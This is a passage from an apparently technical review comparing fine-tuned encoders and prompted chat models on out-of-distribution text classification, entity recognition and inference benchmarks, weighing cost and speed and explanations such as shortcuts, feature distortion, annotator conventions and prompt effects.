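| PsyNIT | Cognitive symptoms, an entity type not in the training data | 25.3 | 35.2 |
| Italian admission tests | Other exam questions | 51.8 | 39.4 |
| MedMCQA, translated | Other exam questions | 37.7 | 28.6 |
| MedQA, translated | Other exam questions | 36.1 | 33.9 |

Fine-tuning raised the average score on the three entity-recognition sets by 20 points and lowered it on the three exam sets by 8. On new clinical notes with the same kind of entity, the fine-tuned model scored six points below its in-distribution score of 59.8. Scores were lower when the definition of the entity changed, and lower still when the entity type was new.

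The fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models also improved on entity recognition, by 24 and 14 points respectively, while their exam scores hardly changed. The paper reports an average of 31.4 on the unseen datasets for the fine-tuned Gemma, but its six scores average 34.4, so its average gain was about seven points, not the reported 3.9.

Ferrazzi and colleagues conclude that larger models generalise more robustly. They published only Qwen3-32B's average over the six sets, so we can't tell whether this is true of entity recognition. If it scored 49.7 on the three entity-recognition sets, as it did on the ID ones, it would need 73.7 on the exams to average 61.7, which is plausible given its ID exam score of 82.8. It would then lead the fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B by 40 points on exams but only 5 on entity recognition. Medical exams test knowledge that a larger model is more likely to have, however developers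 adapt it.

Qwen3-32B also had an advantage because its prompt included four examples from the dataset under test, while the fine-tuned models received none. It therefore faced no shift under the definition that Calderon and colleagues use for prompted models.

### Hate speech and inference

Hate-speech datasets are a common test of transfer because their definitions of hate speech vary. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that combines prompting with a small amount of training. A large language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it targets a protected group, and a decision tree trained on labelled data uses the answers to classify the text. Ordinary fine-tuning usually scored higher on in-distribution data. The question-based method's scores fell less on other datasets, where it matched or beat fine-tuning for several training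 sets and models. The tree's only input is the ten answers, so it can't learn to rely on particular words.

Training on several sources may also help. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), researchers trained a large language model on a collection of hate-speech datasets, leaving out a different one each time. The trained model generally did better on the omitted dataset than the same model did zero-shot. This result and the public XLM-EMO model's lead over its narrowly trained versions suggest that part of the loss in Piccolo and colleagues' grid comes from training on a single source.

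*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) found that larger models transferred better between datasets. Training only a classification head on NV-Embed, a large model that converts texts into vectors, worked better across datasets than fully fine-tuning the smaller E5. Yang and colleagues found that leaving RoBERTa-base frozen was a disadvantage, but the quality of the pretrained model can evidently outweigh this.

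Evidence on prompting for this task is mixed. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) cites one study in which zero-shot models matched fine-tuned ones on some hate-speech benchmarks and another in which fine-tuned encoders beat prompted models on most of 16 text-classification datasets. The paper still treats small encoders as the practical choice, partly because chat models often differ on which posts to remove.

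Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report recent inference scores on ANLI, the adversarial set. They also tested the large models on new items whose premises come from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026.

| Model | ANLI, average of three rounds | New items in MNLI's style |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 71.4 | 98.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6 | 98.2 |
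| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6 | 99.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7 | 99.4 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 56.1 | Not tested |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6 | 98.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4 | 98.2 |

Six of the eight large models beat RoBERTa-large on ANLI zero-shot, even though RoBERTa-large was trained on ANLI's training data. The test is in-distribution for RoBERTa-large, so a change of source can't explain its low score, but ANLI's bias against encoders might. Scores also vary widely among the large models, so size alone doesn't guarantee a good result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, is less than two points ahead of RoBERTa-large.

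The new items are probably free of contamination, and every large model got at least 98% of the MNLI-style ones right, including models that had done poorly on MNLI itself. The new items are easier because volunteers checked them and the researchers kept only those where the volunteers agreed with the intended label. Some of the large models' errors on MNLI may therefore come from debatable items or from MNLI's own way of labelling. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis didn't test a fine-tuned encoder on the new items, so it is unclear whether one would do as well.

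### Cost and speed

When models are similarly accurate, cost may decide which one to use. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four ID tests, using January 2026 prices. The scores are macro-F1.

| Dataset | Best encoder | Best prompted model | Encoders, cost per million texts | Prompted models, cost per million texts |
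|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (sentiment) | 94.84 | 96.48 | $12–33 | $843–2,120 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 94.42 | 94.41 | $5–8 | $192–600 |
| AG News (topic) | 94.63 | 91.35 | $6–10 | $276–1,272 |
| DBPedia (topic) | 99.40 | 98.83 | $7–11 | $463–2,702 |

The SST-2 comparison may favour the encoders. Valdes Gonzalez's training, validation and test sets together are the same size as GLUE's SST-2 training set, which includes many overlapping phrases from the same sentences. A random split of that set could put one phrase from a sentence in the training data and an overlapping phrase in the test data.

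These costs are already out of date for the cheapest chat models. Piccolo and colleagues paid about $19 per million texts for GPT-6 Luna. Luna's price per input token is one twenty-fifth of the GPT-4o price in Valdes Gonzalez's study, so the zero-shot IMDb prompts that cost $843 per million with GPT-4o would cost about $34 with Luna, almost the same as RoBERTa's $33. Piccolo and colleagues also spent only $10.22 on computing to fine-tune 30 tabularisai models, or about 34 cents each, not counting the cost of labelling the data.

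Encoders have a clearer advantage in speed, but it depends on the hardware. Valdes Gonzalez writes in his abstract that encoders respond one to two orders of magnitude faster than prompted models, but his measurements don't support this. RoBERTa, running on two processor cores, took a median of 622 milliseconds to classify an IMDb review, while GPT-4o took 345. On the shorter texts in the other datasets, the encoders were roughly two to four times faster than GPT-4o.

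Piccolo and colleagues ran their encoders on a graphics processor in batches of 32, which took about 3 milliseconds per text. GPT-6 Luna took a median of 1.1 seconds per request, including network time. Using the same model through OpenAI Decisions cut the time to about 0.2 seconds with no loss of accuracy.

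## Why the two kinds of model fail in different places

Researchers have proposed several reasons why fine-tuned models and chat models lose accuracy on different tasks. They proposed most of these explanations after seeing the results, and few of the experiments were designed to test them. However, the explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Where fine-tuned small models should do badly | Where chat models should do badly |
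|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning teaches shortcuts | Texts for which the shortcut gives the wrong label | No particular task |
| Fine-tuning distorts pretrained features | Texts very unlike the training texts | No particular task |
| Chat models have met more kinds of text | Unusual texts and questions that need outside knowledge | Texts that are rare in their own training data |
| Fine-tuned models learn the annotators' conventions | Datasets with different conventions | Tasks whose labels have special definitions |
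| Prompts and answer handling lower chat models' scores | No particular task | Different tasks in different studies, depending on the prompt |

Several of these explanations can predict the same result, so a score that fits one of them is only weak evidence for it. Experiments that change one factor and hold the others fixed provide better evidence. Such experiments exist for shortcuts, feature distortion and prompts, though some used artificial sentences or images. The evidence on conventions is less direct, and the claim that chat models benefit from training on a wider range of text is supported mostly by its consistency with the pattern of results.

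### Word overlap and HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built the HANS test for *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) to detect models that treat shared words as a sign of entailment. It has three kinds of pair, and each is a special case of the one before:

- **Lexical overlap:** the second sentence reuses words from the first in any order. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctor".
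- **Subsequence:** the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first. "The senator near the lawyer danced" contains "the lawyer danced", but it was the senator who danced.
- **Constituent:** the run of words is also a complete grammatical unit. "Probably the artists saw the authors" doesn't establish that the artists saw the authors.

Half of the HANS pairs are entailments. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) explains that a model that always relied on overlap would get all the entailments right and all the other pairs wrong.

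This shortcut usually gives the right label in the MNLI training data. Among pairs with complete lexical overlap, it is right for 2,158 and wrong for only 261. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contains a negation and the second doesn't. A model could get these right by learning a second shortcut, that such a negation means contradiction, without giving up the first.

*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) provides causal evidence that models learn the overlap rule. Its method first trains a limited model on features such as word overlap, then trains the main model to learn what the limited one can't predict. Ordinary training produced models that almost always answered "entailment" on HANS. The method helped most when the limited model used word overlap, and less when the limited model saw only the second sentence, which gives no information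 about overlap.

Word overlap doesn't explain all the errors on HANS, though. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) tested MNLI-fine-tuned models on two sets of sentence pairs with high word overlap but no entailment. The models scored 93.6% on the pairs from MNLI and 56.2% on the pairs from HANS. If overlap alone caused the errors, both scores should be low. HANS also uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive in "The senators were helped by the managers", so many of the errors probably come from unfamiliar grammar.

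Chance also affects how fine-tuned models handle shifted data. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) fine-tuned the same BERT model repeatedly and got similar MNLI scores each time, but accuracy on the lexical-overlap non-entailments in HANS ranged from 5% to 55%. These pairs make up one sixth of HANS, so that range alone could change a model's overall HANS score by about 8 points.

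The evidence on model size is mixed. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) found that increasing model size and training longer both reduce reliance on word overlap. But *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* cites an experiment in which RoBERTa and the far larger GPT-3 did about equally well on HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI.

ELECTRA-large scored 72.87 on HANS after training on RTE, while ChatGPT scored 56.73 zero-shot and 58.20 with 16 RTE examples. If shortcuts explained the chat models' wins, HANS should have been one of their best tests. Even if ELECTRA-large got every entailment right, it must have got about 46% of the other pairs right, so it can't have followed the overlap rule consistently. A lucky training run might account for some of its lead.

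ChatGPT's zero-shot errors don't seem to come from a shortcut either, since Yuan, Zhao and colleagues found GPT-3.5-Turbo about equally accurate on HANS entailments and non-entailments. Adding MNLI examples to the prompt made it much better on entailments and much worse on non-entailments. Reliance on word overlap would produce this pattern, but so would a general preference for answering "entailment", because all HANS pairs have high overlap. In either case, the model prompted with examples made the kind of error that researchers usually blame on fine-tuning.

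### BOSS's curves

In the BOSS study, Yuan and colleagues examined how OOD scores change as ID scores rise, looking for signs of shortcuts. They produced fine-tuned models of varying quality by changing the model size and the number of training steps, examples and trainable weights, then plotted each model's OOD score against its ID score.

| Shape | Where it occurs | Change in OOD score as ID score rises | Proposed cause |
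|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sentiment, entity recognition, two toxicity sets | Rises steadily | Knowledge of the task carries over |
| Bent line | Question answering | Rises slowly, then quickly | Models learn shortcuts first and the task later |
| V | Inference | Falls, then rises | Word overlap distracts weaker models, and stronger ones learn to ignore it |
| Falling line | AdvCivil | Falls | The altered comments no longer contain the shortcuts |

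These causes fit the curves, but the team didn't test them by removing a shortcut. They also deleted outlying points by hand to make the fitted lines clearer. At least three of the curve shapes may have simpler explanations.

The bend in the question-answering curves could come from the percentage scale. Awadalla and colleagues found a nearly straight-line relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores after converting them to logits, and such a line looks curved when plotted in percentages. In BOSS, the fine-tuned model scores 93.14 on SQuAD and 63.77 on NewsQA, a difference of 2.04 in logits. If this difference stayed constant during training, the NewsQA score would rise from 11 to 34 as the SQuAD score rose from 50 to 80, or about 0.8 points per SQuAD point. It would then rise from 34 to 63 as the SQuAD score rose from 80 to 93, or more than 2 points per SQuAD point.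 Yuan and colleagues observed the sharpest bend for SearchQA, which has the largest final gap, and the mildest for NewsQA, as this reasoning predicts.

Label frequencies could explain why the AdvCivil line falls. Other scores suggest that about 90% of the Civil Comments test items are benign and about 80% of AdvCivil's are toxic. Suppose a model learned nothing about toxicity but gradually switched from calling everything toxic to calling everything benign. Its accuracy would rise from 10% to 90% on Civil Comments and fall from 80% to 20% on AdvCivil, which is close to the range of the published plot.

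The V shapes are also open to doubt. On ANLI, accuracy stays between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. On ContractNLI, giving every item the same label probably yields about 46% accuracy, so a model that starts that way can lose accuracy just by varying its answers. This makes the curves much weaker evidence for shortcuts than the training experiment that targeted word overlap.

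### Distorted features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, describe a different problem, which can arise even if the training data contain no misleading patterns. Their argument has four steps:

1. Pretraining produces features that are useful for both the ID and the OOD data. The developer adds a classification head with random or zero weights.
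2. The new head makes large errors at first, so training changes the head and the features together.
3. These changes affect the features of inputs that resemble the training data more than those of other inputs.
4. The head adapts to the changed features. On OOD inputs, whose features have changed less, the head no longer fits.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, the correct output is their sum, and the second number is always zero in training. Pretraining has produced one good feature, which gives both numbers equal weight:

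feature = 0.71 × first + 0.71 × second

The head multiplies this feature by a single number. If the developer trains only the head, it learns to multiply by 1.41. The output is then first + second, which is correct for every input.

Full fine-tuning starts with a multiplier of zero and adjusts the feature as well. The second number is always zero, so the training data never give a reason to change its weight. Under Kumar and colleagues' equations, the feature becomes 1.13 × first + 0.71 × second and the multiplier becomes 0.88. The output is therefore

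first + 0.62 × second

This is still perfect on the training data, but for the input (0, 1) it gives 0.62 instead of 1.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple linear networks. They then tested the prediction on image classification, with ten OOD test sets:

| Training method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
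| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then all weights | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Training only the head beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD sets, and the other two were designed to closely match the ID data. Even when stopped at the best point for the OOD data, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3, compared with 67.1 for head-only training. The third method is the most informative because, like ordinary fine-tuning, it ends by training all the weights. Starting with a better head raised OOD accuracy by almost 10 points, which is good causal evidence for the theory in image models.

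The measured feature changes are less clear-cut. In one experiment, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but only about 13%. Training the head first made both changes nearly 20 times smaller.

Language models gave a different result. When Yang and colleagues tried the three methods with RoBERTa-base on MNLI for GLUE-X, head-only training was worst both in distribution and out of distribution. Training the head first helped slightly. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts that head-only training will do better only if the pretrained features are good and the shift is large.

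MNLI may not meet either condition. RoBERTa learned to fill in masked words, so its frozen summary vector may contain little information about whether one sentence entails another. Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning can do better OOD when the pretrained features are weaker. One of the three OOD sets, MNLI-mismatched, is also very close to the training data.

Some other language results fit the theory. With small training sets, Awadalla et al. and Liu et al. both got more robust models by fine-tuning with a prompt instead of a new output layer.

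But a badly initialised head can't explain T5-large's losses in BOSS, because the team used the output layer from pretraining and trained the model to fill label words into a template. Its score still fell from 90.94 on Amazon reviews to an average of 57.5 on the three out-of-distribution sentiment sets. Feature distortion is probably a real effect of fine-tuning, but there is little evidence that it causes most of the loss on language tasks.

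### Wider reading

Yang and colleagues designed SuperContext on the assumption that the two kinds of model complement each other, because a small model gains "task" knowledge from labelled data while a large model has "domain" knowledge from extensive pretraining. If this is right, chat models should do better than small models on unfamiliar kinds of text and on questions that require facts.

SearchQA, with its quiz-show questions, fits this prediction well, and so do the Italian medical exams, where Qwen3-32B probably had its largest lead.

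Familiarity with a kind of text evidently isn't enough for a model to assign the labels that a dataset requires. Chat models have presumably read many legal documents and social-media posts, but on entity recognition in BOSS, the model fine-tuned on Wikipedia sentences beat both OpenAI models on both kinds of text. ELECTRA-large also beat ChatGPT on paraphrases from Twitter, by 7 to 32 points depending on the training data and the prompt.

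The best causal evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' experiments with small models. Pretraining on more text made the models more robust on inference and sentiment but not on question answering, where broad knowledge might seem most useful. Outsiders can't run this experiment on ChatGPT, and because its training data is undisclosed, the effect of broader training data is hard to separate from contamination.

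In *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue more specifically that fine-tuned encoders are better when labels follow patterns in the wording, and large models are better when a task requires world knowledge or a deeper understanding of meaning. They compared three methods: fine-tuning an encoder, asking a large model (Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3-8B) zero-shot, and training a small classifier on the large model's internal vectors. The table gives the best accuracy for each method.

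| Task | Fine-tuned encoder | Classifier on large model's vectors | Large model, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit hate speech in Chinese | 89.6 | 83.2 | 72.8 |
| The same, disguised with emojis | 85.4 | 79.0 | 69.1 |
| The same, disguised with homophones | 84.5 | 75.5 | 68.6 |
| Legal text in source code | 96.0 | 92.3 | 80.3 |
| Malicious code | 99.7 | 99.7 | 96.1 |
| Detecting false statements | 75.7 | 89.3 | 85.7 |

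The last row fits the knowledge explanation. An encoder can't learn from a limited set of labelled statements whether a statement about something else is true, whereas a large model may already have learned the relevant fact. On hate speech, GPT-4o, a larger model, still had zero-shot F1 scores about 10 points below those of the best encoders.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the encoders' success on disguised hate speech partly to their ability to use context on both sides of a word. However, the encoders also had labelled examples, which the zero-shot models lacked. The middle column helps separate these factors because the classifier learned from the same labels while the large model stayed unchanged. The classifier closed about 12 points of the 16-point gap between zero-shot prompting and the best encoder on legal text, and about 10 of 17 on undisguised hate speech. Much of the large models'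 deficit on these tasks therefore came from a lack of labelled examples.

The team split each dataset at random, so all of these tests were in-distribution. The results help explain why encoders do well on data like their training set, but they don't show which model would do better on data from a new source.

### The annotators' conventions

Labelled examples teach a model both the general task and how the annotators decided doubtful cases. A short prompt seldom explains those decisions. If learning them matters, fine-tuned models should have their largest lead over chat models on in-distribution data, and the lead should shrink on new datasets whose annotators decided such cases differently. Chat models should do best when labels have their everyday meanings.

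In entity recognition, for example, the BOSS prompt names eight types, including "Building", "Location", "Art" and "Product", but doesn't define them. The boundaries between them aren't obvious. When Yuan and colleagues matched another dataset's labels to these types, they classed songs and books as art but albums and magazines as products. A fine-tuned model can learn such distinctions from thousands of examples, while a chat model has to infer them from the type names.

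The results follow the predicted pattern. The fine-tuned model leads text-davinci-003 by 31 points on the in-distribution test, 12 on CoNLL, 3 on WNUT and 2 on E-NER. In the BOSS version of E-NER, all legal entities are labelled "miscellaneous", a rule that neither model could have learned from the Few-NERD examples.

The paraphrase results also fit this explanation, since MRPC and QQP define a match differently. ELECTRA-large did badly on QQP after training on MRPC, and ChatGPT beat it on QQP without being given any examples.

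ChatGPT's zero-shot score on MRPC was only 42, perhaps because it applied a stricter standard of equivalence than the annotators. Sixteen examples from another dataset, QQP, raised the score to 79. They can't have taught the model MRPC's exact rule, but they may have made it more likely to call two sentences equivalent.

*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison of fine-tuned encoders and nine large models, on 14 datasets in English and five South Slavic languages. The tasks were to classify parliamentary speeches by sentiment (three labels) and topic (22), web pages by genre (eight), and news articles by topic (17). The large models worked zero-shot, with a short definition of each label.

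On sentiment, seven of the nine large models generally matched or beat the fine-tuned encoder, while the other two, GPT-3.5-Turbo and a distilled DeepSeek model, did consistently worse. On genre and topic, the encoders beat most of the large models. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues attribute this to sentiment being a familiar idea, whereas genre and topic labels follow specific guidelines. Across all the datasets, GPT-5 had the best average rank (2.29), followed by GPT-4o (2.36) and the encoders (3.21), so the best chat models did well even with specialized label sets.

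Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The South Slavic genre sets have only 80 texts each, and the researchers removed difficult examples from them, which probably helped the encoder. Only the sentiment datasets are public, so the large models may have seen them in training, which could have contributed to their success on that task.

Two of the researchers had introduced the news encoder in a paper on training a topic classifier with labels from a large language model and no manually annotated data. If the encoder was trained this way, human annotators' conventions can't explain its good results. It may simply have learned to apply the large model's labels more consistently. Genre is therefore the better evidence for the conventions explanation.

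Stacey and colleagues' experiment comes closer to a causal test because it compares the same two chat models before and after fine-tuning. Training on SNLI raised both models' in-distribution accuracy but lowered their accuracy on the challenge sets. Learning SNLI's conventions could produce this trade-off, but so could learning shortcuts or distorting useful features. A more direct test of the role of conventions would be to give a chat model the full annotation guidelines and measure how much its score improves compared with a short prompt.

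### Prompts, label bias and answer handling

Some of the chat models' errors may come from how researchers used them. Three of the studies tested gpt-3.5-turbo on MNLI or similar data and got very different results.

| Experiment | Test data | Examples in prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperContext | MNLI-mismatched and SNLI | 0 | 41.54 |
| SuperContext | MNLI-mismatched and SNLI | 16 | 64.24 |
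| GLUE-X | MNLI-mismatched, SNLI and SICK | 3 | 66.01 |
| BOSS | MNLI-matched | 0 | 68.78 |
| BOSS | MNLI-matched | Some, from MNLI | 68.12 |

The test sets differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But the two sections of MNLI are about equally hard for fine-tuned models, and ChatGPT's zero-shot score on the mismatched section alone was 43.85 in the SuperContext experiment, 25 points below its zero-shot score in BOSS. The BOSS prompt only told the model to solve the inference task and listed the three possible labels.

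ELECTRA-large scores about 89 on either section. It therefore leads zero-shot ChatGPT by 45 points with the SuperContext result and by about 20 with the BOSS result. More than half of the larger lead seems to depend on the prompt, the model version or how answers were handled.

In the table, the solved examples added 23 points in the SuperContext experiment and nothing in BOSS, where the zero-shot score was already higher. They may have made up for an unclear prompt by showing the model how to answer. If they had taught it something essential about inference, they should have helped in both experiments.

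Examples in a prompt can also push a model toward one label. In BOSS, LLaMA-7B appeared to label almost everything benign, seemingly because of the Civil Comments examples in its prompt. Adding them raised its accuracy on Civil Comments from 67.72 to 89.70 but lowered it on AdvCivil from 43.70 to 20.17. The nearly 70-point gap between the two final scores is probably due to this bias toward one label, though without the earlier scores it could be mistaken for the effect of a change of source.

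Strict output formats cause another kind of failure. BOSS's entity-recognition prompt requires one line that lists all eight entity types, with special separators and the word "None" for each missing type. With this prompt, LLaMA-7B scored less than 1 on all four entity-recognition sets. It may have recognised some names but failed to produce the required format. Fine-tuned encoders don't have this problem because they can only choose among the permitted labels.

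Answer format matters less for stronger models. In Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues' tests, the distilled DeepSeek model returned made-up labels for 8% of the news articles and 4% of the web pages. Four other open or commercial models did so less than 1% of the time, too rarely to explain their lower scores on genre and topic.

Prompt wording also seems to matter less than it did in 2023, since it had little effect on GPT-6 Luna in Piccolo and colleagues' tests. Poor prompts may explain much of ChatGPT's weakness on inference in the early studies, but they are unlikely to explain GPT-6 Luna's 21-point deficit on GoEmotions. The unusual meaning of that dataset's "joy" label is a more plausible explanation.
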